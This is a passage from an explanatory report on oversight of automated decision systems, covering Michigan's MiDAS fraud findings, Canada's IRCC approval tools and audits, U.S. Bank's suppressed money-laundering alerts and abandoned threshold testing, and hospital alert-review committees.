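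The content of the appeals was more useful than their number. On 29 April 2014 an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding that he attributed to "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", and in July another judge wrote that the system could not read the fact-finding information. The agency kept issuing findings without human review for more than a year. An obvious response to either decision would have been to review a targeted sample of cases with faxed or converted records, along with a random sample to show how widespread the problem was.

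Neither the state's announcement nor the Free Press investigation explains why nobody drew a sample. Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to save money by removing human review from the claims process, and my inference is that the agency may have seen checking as the expense it was trying to eliminate. State officials refused to tell the Free Press how the false accusations happened, and when its reporters asked about the lost data, a spokesman replied that most of the agency's leadership had changed since then.

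## Canada's automatic approval of immigration applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, gives its software less power than Michigan did when it let software issue fraud accusations that no one had checked. Most of IRCC's approval tools can only decide in the applicant's favour, and only on part of the application, and officers re-examine some of those decisions in full. IRCC publishes a good deal about how it reviews the tools but very little about what the reviews find, so most evidence on results comes from outside the department.

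### What the tools can approve

An applicant has to pass two assessments. One is eligibility, which covers the programme's own requirements, such as having enough money for a course of study, and the other is admissibility, which covers reasons to keep a person out, mainly crime, security and health.

According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool first sorts incoming applications by complexity. The tool approves eligibility in routine cases, and an officer assesses eligibility by hand in the rest. For visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer, IRCC says officers still approve most of the applications they assess by hand. In all cases, an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's approval. The tools cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

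The department started in 2018 with visitor visa applications from China and India, because of their volume. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of a routine application from someone whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. It claims that officers and software together assess the eligibility of routine applications 87 per cent faster. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, the department added spouses already in Canada in 2021, then visitor visa applications from all other countries in 2022 and spouses abroad in 2024.

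IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two exceptions to the rule that an officer makes the final decision: the electronic travel authorization (an entry clearance for air travellers who don't need a visa) and a temporary measure for Ukrainians. In both, software can approve the whole application. IRCC completed an impact assessment for the Ukrainian measure but not for the travel authorization, which it built before the government required such assessments, so one of the most powerful tools has the least public documentation.

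A tool that cannot refuse applications can still mistakenly approve someone who is not eligible, or send a simple case to an officer and make the applicant wait unnecessarily. IRCC's sampling is meant to catch the mistaken approvals.

### Officers' rules and machine-learned rules

IRCC calls all these tools "models", including several that involve no machine learning. IRCC's list separates them by where the rules come from.

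| Applications | Source of the rules | What the software can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Work-permit extensions and post-graduation work permits | Officers | Eligibility |
| International Experience Canada work permits | Officers | Eligibility |
| Private sponsorship of refugees | Officers | The sponsor's part only |
| Electronic travel authorization | Officers | The whole application |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (temporary) | Officers | The whole application |
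| Visitor visas from abroad | Officers and machine learning | Eligibility |
| Visitor records | Officers and machine learning | Eligibility |
| Spouses and partners, in Canada and abroad | Officers and machine learning | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant |

Machine learning derives a rule from officers' past decisions by estimating how likely an officer would be to approve a similar application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, summarises a review of the visitor-visa tool by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The tool uses a decision tree, which divides past files by a series of questions until most files in each group have the same outcome. Refusals were relatively rare in those files, so the developers left some approvals out of the training data to make refusals a larger share of it. The Council praised the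 tree's transparency but suggested trying more complex methods, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because the alternatives are harder to explain.

The result is a set of if-then conditions that a lawyer can read. People review them before use, and the software cannot adopt new ones by itself. This is presumably what IRCC means when it tells the minister that it does not use "intelligent automation", even though it uses machine learning to approve eligibility.

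A readable rule may still be hard to justify. An officer who writes a rule can give a reason for it, but a learned rule reflects only that officers usually approved files with certain features. If officers were once more sceptical of one group of applicants than the evidence warranted, the learned rules can reproduce that pattern, and comparing the tool's decisions with those of today's officers may not reveal the problem. The National Research Council also endorsed retraining the tool every three months. Each retraining can change the conditions in the rules, so a legal review at launch covers only the first set.

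### Who reviews the rules and who reviews the cases

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a review of the work-permit extension tools' rules before launch and "at regular intervals afterward". Experienced officers, lawyers, policy staff, data scientists and senior executives check that the rules are logical, understandable, non-discriminatory and consistent with the eligibility criteria. The assessment doesn't specify the interval.

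According to IRCC, lawyers review the rules for conflicts with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and with the legislation. Policy staff compare the rules with government guidance on automated decisions, migration officers judge whether each rule is relevant to the programme, and data analysts check that the rules group applications consistently.

Officers also review individual cases. For visitor visas, IRCC sends a percentage of the applications that the tool selected for automatic approval to full human review, and calls this a "feedback loop". For work-permit extensions, the review checks whether officers reach the same positive decision as the tool.

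The records seem adequate for tracing a fault. In the work-permit assessment, IRCC reports that its audit trail identifies which version of the system was used for each decision, and that it logs overrides and changes. The department gave these answers itself in a questionnaire that mostly asks for a yes or no. It also reports that its procedures for testing data for bias are not public, and it keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

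At IRCC, the mixed group reviews the rules and officers review the cases, whereas in the meeting described in the first section, people from several departments judged the same files. A lawyer reading a list of rules may think it sensible to favour previous visitors. Without the file, she would not see that an applicant has since lost the job and home that made his return likely. The officer who found such a case could still tell her about it, but the work-permit assessment does not explain how a disagreement over a file leads to a change in a rule.

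### The outside review of the work-permit tool

The most detailed account of case sampling concerns International Experience Canada, a programme that lets young people from partner countries work in Canada. Its tool, launched on 7 November 2023, uses only officers' rules. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the tool before launch because government policy required a review by an outside expert.

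According to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the reviewers worked from documents that IRCC supplied, including the logical rules, the impact assessment and a proposed plan for quality assurance. They found the tool "highly accurate" and had no significant concerns about its use. The published summary gives no accuracy figure. The reviewers made two recommendations:

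- IRCC should describe its monitoring more clearly and identify the position or team responsible for auditing the tool and responding to concerns.
- It should explain how it would keep officers from relying too much on the tool. The reviewers worried that officers who knew the tool had approved a person's eligibility might be less strict about admissibility and the final decision.

In response, IRCC updated its quality assurance strategy to define who does what. Twice a week, the system picks a random sample of applications for processing staff to assess in full manually. The department's analytics centre produces weekly statistics, which may become fortnightly or monthly after three months if the main measures meet expectations. If the statistics show irregularities that could indicate abuse, a targeted review follows. The Integrity Risk Management Branch proposes remedies to the programme's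 owners.

Naming a branch improves on the plan, which left outsiders unsure who was responsible. But the branch only makes proposals, and IRCC describes only one trigger for further review, suspected abuse by applicants. If officers kept disagreeing with the tool about honest applications, somebody would presumably act, but IRCC does not identify that person in its response. It also does not explain whether the random sample was new or already part of the plan that the reviewers read.

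IRCC gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable a weekly figure is. Suppose staff assessed 100 automatically approved files a week. A week without a disagreement would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent, and thirteen such weeks would lower that limit to about 0.2 per cent. On those numbers, three months is a reasonable time to wait before making the reports less frequent. IRCC does not say that the sampling may also become less frequent. With monthly reports, a sudden fault, such as a broken data feed, could go unnoticed for longer.

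### Guarding against automation bias

To limit automation bias, IRCC leaves the tool's rules out of the manual that officers use, so an officer can't reason that the tool has already checked a particular document. The reviewers were worried about officers knowing that the tool had approved an applicant. Officers can still infer that the tool approved the applicant's eligibility when they have to assess only admissibility. With the work-permit extension tools, officers receive a spreadsheet showing how the tool sorted each application. IRCC presents the result neutrally and trains officers not to let it influence them.

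The random sample could be a better safeguard if a sampled file looks like any other manual file, because the officer's review would then be blind. If the file is marked as a quality check, she knows what the software decided and that somebody will compare her answer with it. IRCC didn't specify in its response to the reviewers whether sampled files are marked.

Automation bias can also work against applicants, because an officer may assume that something is wrong with a file that the tool did not approve. IRCC acknowledged the risk that such files "could be refused at a higher rate" after launch, and says in its 2026 briefing note that officers are trained not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. But a sample of automatic approvals cannot show whether the training works. To find out, IRCC would need to compare refusal rates for similar files before and after launch,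 or give officers some files without any indication of how the tool had sorted them.

### The federal directive and the missing agreement rate

These reviews take place under a government-wide policy, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive has four impact levels, with stricter requirements as the likely effect on people increases. The tools for visitor visas and work-permit extensions are at level two, which covers moderate effects that are probably reversible. The 2023 text allowed level-two systems to make decisions without direct human involvement and required a human to make the final decision only at levels three and four. IRCC goes beyond that text by keeping an officer at the end of the process.

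The same text required departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, guard against unintentional ones, and publish information about each system's effectiveness and efficiency. The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* lists the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability at senior level, and better testing and monitoring. The accompanying impact questionnaire became more detailed and now leaves more room for written explanations. Stronger accountability might refer to a change in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from November 2024. The 2023 text let the deputy head, the department's top official, assign responsibility for a system to anyone, while the draft specified a senior official.

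Peer review still applies at level two and above. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into production.

The obvious way to measure how well an approval tool works is to check how often officers who assess the same files agree with it. IRCC mentions such comparisons in its public explanation of the tools, its visitor-visa briefing, its work-permit assessment and its response to the peer review, but gives no agreement rate in any of them. It does give a figure for speed, 87 per cent faster, but that does not show whether the tool approves the right people.

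Secrecy about the rules does not explain why the details of the review were left out. If applicants learned that officers had agreed with the tool on, say, 1,480 of 1,500 sampled files, they would be no closer to knowing which features make a file routine. An outsider who knew the number of files and how they were selected could calculate a margin of error. Without that information, nobody outside the government can check whether "highly accurate" is true.

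### Longer waits for people the tool passed over

The Auditor General, who reports to Parliament, examined the tool for sponsored spouses and partners already living in Canada. Since April 2021, the tool has approved eligibility in routine applications and left the rest to officers. Officers were supposed to spend some of the time saved on the manual cases, so that everyone would wait less.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) found that IRCC had completed the required assessments, including a peer review, and had a plan to verify that the tool's decisions matched those an officer would make. But IRCC did not monitor whether the tool was reducing waits for all applicants. Applications approved by the tool took an average of 7.7 months to complete, compared with 9.5 months for those assessed manually by officers.

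The difference was larger for some nationalities. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual processing, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Indian and South Korean applicants received automatic approvals at higher rates and had shorter waits than average.

These figures do not prove that the tool caused the delays. The auditors pointed out that manual cases may be more complex because of conditions in particular countries. However, IRCC had not examined how much complexity affected processing times, or given the manual queue enough additional staff to reduce the delays. The averages may also understate the gap, since they leave out people who were still waiting.

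IRCC set out its defence in *PACP* (2023), a briefing for the parliamentary committee on public accounts. By then, officers had completed more than 63,500 applications sorted by the tool. IRCC argued that the tool does not put any application on hold or move routine ones to the front. It said an application may need an officer because information is missing, a foreign marriage certificate is unfamiliar, or a child's custody is at issue. Such cases take longer with or without software, so the department did not expect the two waiting times to become equal.

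The annual limit on admissions also helps explain the gap. Canada sets a target for new permanent residents each year, so officers complete a roughly fixed number of applications. If the automatically approved files are ready first, they can take places that manual files would otherwise have filled, even though the software puts nothing on hold. The auditors found that IRCC knew it was completing the automatic approvals faster to meet higher targets while the manual cases were "being left behind".

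IRCC agreed with the Auditor General's recommendation to examine the gap. It promised a monitoring report at the start of January 2024 and, if extra staff could narrow the gap, a plan by 1 April. The minister's briefing note of February 2026 reports no result from either. Its suggested answer is that complexity "will always be a key factor" in how long an application takes.

The department may already have the data to find out how much of the gap between 7.7 and 9.5 months is due to the complexity of the files. If it picks routine spousal files for full manual review at random, as it does with International Experience Canada, those files are on average no more complex than the routine files it doesn't pick. If the sampled files took 9.5 months, the manual queue itself would account for the gap. If they took 7.7 months, complexity would be the better explanation. This comparison works only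 if sampled files wait in the same queue as other manually reviewed files, but it would take little extra work, since the department has to assess the sampled files anyway.

The auditors' comparison took even less work, because it needed only dates from IRCC's own data and nobody had to open a file and judge it. The department had planned to check whether the tool's decisions were right, but it overlooked what happened to applicants when the tool made no decision.

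### Problem cases that nobody followed up

A second audit, from March 2026, shows what can happen after a quality check finds a problem. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *International Student Program Reforms* describes three investigations in which IRCC identified 800 study permits, issued between 2018 and 2023, whose holders had used fraudulent documents or misrepresented information.

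Most of the 800 later applied for something else. Of these, 501 applied for a study-permit extension or another temporary permit, and 351 succeeded. Another 124 applied for permanent residence, and 105 got it. A further 110 claimed asylum.

Tara Lang, the official responsible for admissibility, told a parliamentary committee that a quality assurance exercise had found the cases, according to a Canadian Press report in Narcity's *IRCC acting on auditor recommendations* (2026). Ted Gallivan, who had become the department's top civil servant on the day the audit appeared, said he had "obtained no explanation" for the failure to pursue them. Lang said that every case now carries an alert and that the department is reviewing them all.

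Neither the audit summary nor the officials' reported testimony indicates that software approved these permits. Most came through the Student Direct Stream, a route that Canada has since closed, and the study-permit tool on IRCC's public list only assigns applications to officers. The case is evidence about the department's follow-up. Someone had found the false documents, but the information apparently did not reach the officers who handled the later applications, or did not stop them from approving those applications.

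Lack of money contributed to a larger backlog of the same kind. The department flagged about 153,000 students in 2023 and 2024 as possibly breaking the conditions of their permits, but had funding to investigate only 2,000 a year. It completed 3,105 investigations and confirmed 50 breaches. In 1,654 of the investigations, the student never replied. Gallivan has since promised to review all the cases and sort out the budget afterwards.

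### The new tool for study-permit extensions

Follow-up matters more now that IRCC has designed a tool to approve the eligibility of students who want to extend their stay. According to the federal Open Government Portal, the department released the tool's impact assessment on 12 November 2025 and modified its entry there in March 2026.

Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) summarises the assessment. The tool uses a decision tree and will sort every extension application made inside Canada. Its developers left out data from before 2024 because Canada changed the student programme around the start of that year, and older decisions would have trained the tool on outdated rules. As with the other tools, an officer who does not see the tool's rules checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Scheduled audits will compare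 the tool's decisions with officers', and the team will compare error rates between demographic groups.

That last check goes beyond an overall agreement rate, but it needs a larger sample.

The Auditor General wants IRCC to tighten its controls on extensions for students who first came through the Student Direct Stream. An automatic check may classify an application with a false bank statement as routine unless someone has recorded a suspicion on the file. The alerts on the 800 files could prevent this if the new tool sends those files to an officer, as IRCC's work-permit tools do with cases that have known admissibility concerns.

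It is unclear whether the extension tool is running yet. Departments must publish the impact assessment before a system goes into production, so its publication does not prove that IRCC has launched the tool. The department's public list of tools still omitted it in June 2026. The assessment also mentions an earlier automation project that IRCC discontinued, and knowing why would help in judging its replacement.

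### What applicants can find out

Das and colleagues in Toronto wanted to know whether this documentation helps the people whose applications the tools sort. They compared the impact assessment and peer review of the visitor-visa tool with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by subject, then closely read three groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas.

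They describe three gaps between the official account and the applicants' accounts. One is a gap in knowledge. IRCC reports that the tool is easy to explain, yet applicants try to work out the criteria from one another's results. In one post, a traveller with a four-hour layover in Canada had been refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop. The writer asked, "Is this not enough?"

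Another gap is that applicants wonder whether their nationality, their visa office or an existing American visa will affect the result, while the official documents describe one procedure for everyone. The third gap concerns time. IRCC rated the visitor-visa tool's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the tool can only approve applications, but a pregnant woman on Reddit explained that her parents had already been refused visas once and that she needed them with her before the birth in November.

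The study is better evidence of what applicants understand than of what the tool does. The three groups made up only about 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160, and people who have just been refused are probably more likely to write than people who got a visa in a week. Some of the quoted posts concern other permits. The researchers could not tell how the tool had sorted any of the writers' applications, and officers made all the refusals. The officer who was not convinced by the traveller's 1,500 dollars may never have seen a triage result.

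Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, said in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that applicants have no formal way to challenge how a tool has classified their application, and that the records have no simple notation showing whether a tool played a part. IRCC replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. For systems at level two, the 2023 text of the directive also required the explanation of a refusal to include the system's role in the decision. IRCC may hold that a tool which can only approve has no role in a refusal. That would be easier to accept if the department had shown that officers are no more likely to refuse an application the tool does not approve than they would have been before the tool existed.

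## U.S. Bank's tests of transactions that raised no alert

At IRCC, an officer assesses every application that the software does not approve. A bank's monitoring software lets most payments through without anyone looking at them, so nobody notices when it misses one it should have flagged. In below-threshold testing, investigators look for such misses by examining a sample of cases that fell just short of the threshold and deciding whether the bank should have looked at them. U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest bank at the time of the 2018 settlements, ran these tests from at least 2007. Its investigators kept finding suspicious activity that the bank had not reported, and in April 2012 the bank stopped testing.

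### How a payment becomes a report

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which uses the reports with law enforcement to investigate money laundering and other crimes. Each one is called a suspicious activity report, or SAR. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the decision that penalised U.S. Bank, the duty covers transactions totalling at least $5,000 where the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of three things:

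- The money comes from crime, or the customer is disguising the fact that it does.
- The customer is trying to evade the reporting rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

Under the third ground, an investigator can file a report without evidence of any particular crime if a payment is unusual and she can't explain it.

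From April 2004, U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial product called SearchSpace, in which it ran two kinds of check. U.S. Bancorp, the bank's parent company, described them in a statement of facts that it agreed with prosecutors and published with its *Form 8-K* (2018), a notice to investors. The "Security Blanket" scored each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer. "Queries" were rules that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity. Either could raise an alert for an investigator in the anti-money-laundering (AML) department, who would close it or turn it into a suspicious activity report (SAR).

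### One round of tuning

Banks periodically adjust their thresholds, which is called tuning. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), published by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, lists tuning among the key processes of a monitoring system.

Suppose a rule raises an alert when a customer's outgoing wire transfers reach $100,000 in a month (the numbers in this example are invented). To test the threshold, the bank randomly selects 100 customers with alerts just above it and 100 customers just below it who raised no alert. The bank mixes the files before giving them to investigators. It can't hide the amounts, so the review is blind only if the investigators don't know exactly where the threshold is. The next quarter, the bank tests customers in the next lower range of amounts.

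| Monthly wires | Alert before the test? | Customers per quarter | Reviewed | Suspicious | Estimated suspicious per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $110,000 | Yes | 800 | 100 | 12 | 96 |
| $90,000 to $100,000 | No | 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 90 |
| $80,000 to $90,000 (next quarter) | No | 1,300 | 100 | 1 | 13 |

The samples are too small to establish a difference between the first two rates, 12 and 9 per cent. The bank therefore has no evidence that customers' activity becomes more suspicious at $100,000, and it is probably missing between 50 and 160 reportable cases a quarter in the band just below.

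Lowering the threshold to $90,000 would add 1,000 alerts a quarter. If each takes two hours, that is 2,000 hours of work, or about four more investigators. The tuning committee, which includes the head of AML, an investigator, a data analyst and someone who controls the budget, agrees to lower the threshold and hire four people. In the next quarter, investigators find only one suspicious customer among the 100 they review from the band below $90,000. Going lower would mean reviewing 1,300 more alerts to find perhaps 13 more cases, so the committee stops there. The reporting rule does not set a percentage at which to stop, and another committee might reasonably have continued.

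The record of the change gives the old and new thresholds, the results of both samples, the extra staff and the approver's name. *Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021), guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), likewise says that a compliance officer or senior management should approve changes and that banks should document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them.

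A below-threshold test, unlike most sampling, can create legal duties. If investigators find nine suspicious customers, the bank must report all nine, and it has reason to believe there are more among the customers it didn't sample.

### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

On the vendor's recommendation, U.S. Bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of one for every transaction above a certain risk score. When unusual activity increased, a transaction therefore needed a higher score to raise an alert.

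Although the bank was growing, it reduced the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It had 22 Queries and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. Under a separate 90-day rule, an account that had recently raised a Query alert could not raise another, however suspicious the new activity was. A 2013 review of just three Queries, cited by FinCEN, concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice) appeared in the alerts for wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

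The bank set its caps on alerts according to how many investigators it had. It had between 25 and 30 for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in internal documents that staffing increasingly determined the limits on alerts, and that this was a risk.

### What the tests found

Each month, AML staff tested a small sample of items that fell less than 10 per cent outside the alert threshold. By October 2009, they had tested 47, and 17 had resulted in a SAR. The AML officer, who ran the department, reported the rate to the chief compliance officer as 26 per cent, but 17 out of 47 is 36 per cent. He may have divided 17 by 64, the sum of 17 and 47. With only 47 cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from 24 to 50 per cent, so even at the low end, about one in four of the uninvestigated items would have been reportable.

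The rates did not improve. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests told the AML officer that SAR rates for the four Queries tested had averaged between 30 and 80 per cent over the past year. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50 per cent for the same year. The Department of Justice describes the results as regularly above 25 per cent and as high as 80 per cent. None of these accounts gives the number of cases behind the 2011 figures but, as with Michigan's fraud findings, rates this high would be alarming even in a small sample.

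The bank's own investigators had judged the cases by the legal standard, and the bank had filed the reports, so it would also have been hard to dismiss the results as the work of overcautious reviewers. An executive who tried would have had to argue that the bank was filing reports it didn't need to file.

The tests could not measure how much the bank was missing in total. When it later re-examined past transactions in a look-back, it generated 24,179 new alerts, which led to 2,121 SARs, or about 9 per cent. The look-back included other kinds of transactions, but the rate would probably have been lower anyway, because activity far below a threshold is usually less suspicious than activity just below it. The tests therefore did not show that half of all suppressed alerts were reportable. They did justify lowering the thresholds by one step and testing again, as the committee did in the invented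 example.

The tests also covered only transactions that the software examined. From May 2009, people without an account could send money through Western Union at the bank's branches, and those transfers never entered SearchSpace. A look-back at six months of Western Union transactions led to 431 SARs. Testing just below existing thresholds could not have found these transfers, because no threshold applied to them. This is the incomplete-list problem from the section on sampling, and the remedy is to check which transactions reach the software.

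### Why the thresholds stayed where they were

In a memo of 1 December 2009, the AML officer told the chief compliance officer that his staff was "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should investigate more alerts. He asked for a meeting about hiring. According to U.S. Bancorp, he got no answer, so he sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

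Members of the tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds but did not have the staff to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012, the bank ended the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold and be investigated anyway. The employee who proposed this argument acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the threshold. The argument also did not account for the delay in investigating those who did. The colleague who wrote the minutes deliberately left out the main reason, that the tests were producing high SAR rates the bank lacked the resources to act on. He knew that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main supervisor, could ask to see the minutes.

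New managers were slow to solve the problem. An AML officer who joined in July 2012 ordered an end to the fixed number of Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the fixed number with score thresholds chosen to produce about as many alerts, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. The caps on Queries remained until 2014. In a 2013 draft presentation for the chief executive, the new officers warned that the caps could lead to missed reports and fines. The chief compliance officer from the earlier period, who still oversaw the AML programme, removed the references to caps.

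The OCC had some of the evidence too. Its examiner had repeatedly warned the bank against basing its monitoring on the size of its staff. In reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents that included monthly alert targets and below-threshold results. But bank officials did not disclose that resources determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts. In early 2014, a new OCC examiner found evidence of the restrictions. The examiner had previously worked at U.S. Bank, which may have helped.

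The sampling worked well. It was cheap and frequent, and experienced people judged the cases by the right standard. But the committee that saw the results could not hire anyone, and the executive who received the request for staff could ignore it. The first section suggests requiring whoever declines to change a rule to explain why in writing. U.S. Bank had a written explanation for ending the tests, but it was misleading. A stronger safeguard would be to treat ending a test as a change to the system and require approval from someone who sees the raw results and whose budget does not pay for the investigators.

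U.S. Bancorp agreed to these facts as part of a settlement and promised not to contradict them. The managers were not parties to the settlement, so some may remember events differently.

### Penalties and remedies

The bank carried out the look-back under an order from the OCC that it agreed to in October 2015. The 2,121 late SARs covered about $719 million in transactions, and 1,528 of these reports resulted from the suppression of alerts. Each review covered only six months, and FinCEN concluded that a review of the whole period would have found many more.

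The financial penalties followed on 15 February 2018. U.S. Bancorp agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspended charges for two years and required prosecutors to drop them if the company complied. The agreement also settled a charge over Scott Tucker, a customer who had used the bank to launder money from illegal payday lending, so the forfeiture covered more than the alert caps. The OCC (2018) imposed a $75 million penalty and the Federal Reserve one of $15 million. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty but said it would accept $70 million and count payments to the other authorities towards the rest. After these credits, the company paid $613 million in total.

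In 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations.

By the time of the settlement, U.S. Bancorp reported that it had:

- removed the fixed limits on Security Blanket alerts and the caps on Queries, and expanded what the Queries covered
- stopped processing Western Union transfers for people without an account
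- replaced SearchSpace and the AML department
- spent more than $200 million on software, technology and staff
- increased its AML and related compliance staff by 156 per cent, to 540 full-time employees, including 228 whose work included investigating alerts.

Staffing was therefore a large part of the remedy, as the AML officer had suggested in 2009. The statement of facts does not mention whether the bank resumed below-threshold testing, although the extra investigators would allow it to act on the results.

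### When to raise a threshold

U.S. Bank's initial reason for cutting Security Blanket alerts was respectable. Queries were more likely to detect suspicious activity, so the committee wanted investigators to spend their time on those. If a bank never raises a threshold, its investigators may spend most of their time on innocent customers and too little on the cases that matter.

Testing alerts just above a threshold can show whether a bank can safely raise it. In the invented example, suppose that investigators had reviewed 100 alerts between $100,000 and $110,000 and found nothing suspicious. Raising the threshold to $110,000 would save 1,600 hours a quarter. The true rate of reportable cases in that band could still be about 3 per cent, so the bank might miss up to 24 of them. Another rule might catch some of these, which the bank should check before it makes the change. If investigators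 could spend the same 1,600 hours on a different rule, where 30 per cent of the cases just below the threshold are reportable, they would find about 240 cases, compared with the 24 the bank might miss.

This comparison requires tests on both sides, and the results at U.S. Bank supported the opposite of what it did. The bank moved investigators from the Security Blanket to the Queries, then also capped the largest Queries, and kept those caps when tests showed that half the cases below them were reportable. A shortage of investigators can justify choosing one group of alerts over another, but it does not show that the neglected alerts are harmless. FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered staffing-based numerical caps reckless.

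In *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a paper on software-assisted tuning, Deloitte points out that a bank can estimate the cost of a false alert from the time staff spend on it, but has no good way to estimate the cost of missing a suspicious transaction. Deloitte also warns that wanting to keep costs low can influence how analysts judge the extra alerts in a below-threshold test. U.S. Bank's investigators seem to have judged the cases fairly, and cost became decisive only when the committee had to act on them. CBUAE has a related concern, and wants independent checks that tools for reducing false alerts are not also suppressing reportable activity.

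### What US supervisors now expect

The OCC had been asking for an independent check of SearchSpace since 2008. In 2010, it found that the person who validated the system for the bank was also responsible for it. The bank's practice stayed much the same afterward. The SearchSpace manager wrote a validation twice a year and asked a colleague to sign that it made sense, assuring him that he was not vouching for anything. The manager told him that hiring outsiders would cost at least "tens of thousands".

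For 15 years, the main American guidance on such checks was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2011, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the older guidance applied to AML systems.

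The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge" of a model, meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing in the organisation to get changes made. U.S. Bank's tuning committee had the expertise to see the problem but lacked that standing. The guidance also describes two continuing checks. Ongoing monitoring is meant to detect drift in a model's performance, and outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what actually happened. A below-threshold test is a form of outcomes analysis for cases in which the model raised no alert, though the guidance does not prescribe it. The same principles apply to vendor products such as SearchSpace.

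The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The Security Blanket, which scored how unusual a transaction was, would probably count as a model. A simple Query might not, even though the high SAR rates came from tests of Queries.

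U.S. Bank's penalties did not depend on model guidance. The Bank Secrecy Act and the regulations under it require banks to have internal controls, independent testing, someone responsible for compliance, and training. The agencies can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of a model. A bank that capped its alerts today to match its staffing could not defend itself on the grounds that the 2026 guidance is voluntary.

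A bank like U.S. Bank might be less likely to face a long review of past transactions. In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit supervisory look-backs (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). If those limits apply to AML cases, supervisors will find it harder to learn how many reports such a bank failed to file.

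The agencies' 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies planned to ask for public comment on how banks use them. An opinion article in American Banker argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems, even though there is no published framework to refer to. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the OCC had since issued a framework to help examiners review banks' use of what it calls super intelligence. The framework sets no new expectations for banks.

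## Hospital committees that review computer alerts

U.S. Bank restricted its alerts so much that investigators missed much of what they should have seen, but hospitals more often have too many alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software compares the order with the patient's electronic record. It may warn her that the patient is allergic to the drug, that it interacts with another one, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. These warnings are part of clinical decision support, a group of tools that also includes reminders and standard sets of orders.

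Clinicians accept only about one alert in ten, according to *Why do users override alerts?*, a study that used a language model to summarise their comments. Some dismissals are sensible, but a doctor who has dismissed many irrelevant warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it, a problem called alert fatigue. To reduce it, some hospitals have committees or programmes that decide which alerts to narrow, redesign or switch off.

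### What an override can show

An alert is an automated recommendation, and the clinician makes the decision. She often has information about the patient that the software lacks, so her decision to override an alert is evidence about the rule behind it. An override does not prove the rule wrong, because she may be in a hurry, mistaken, or planning to follow the advice later.

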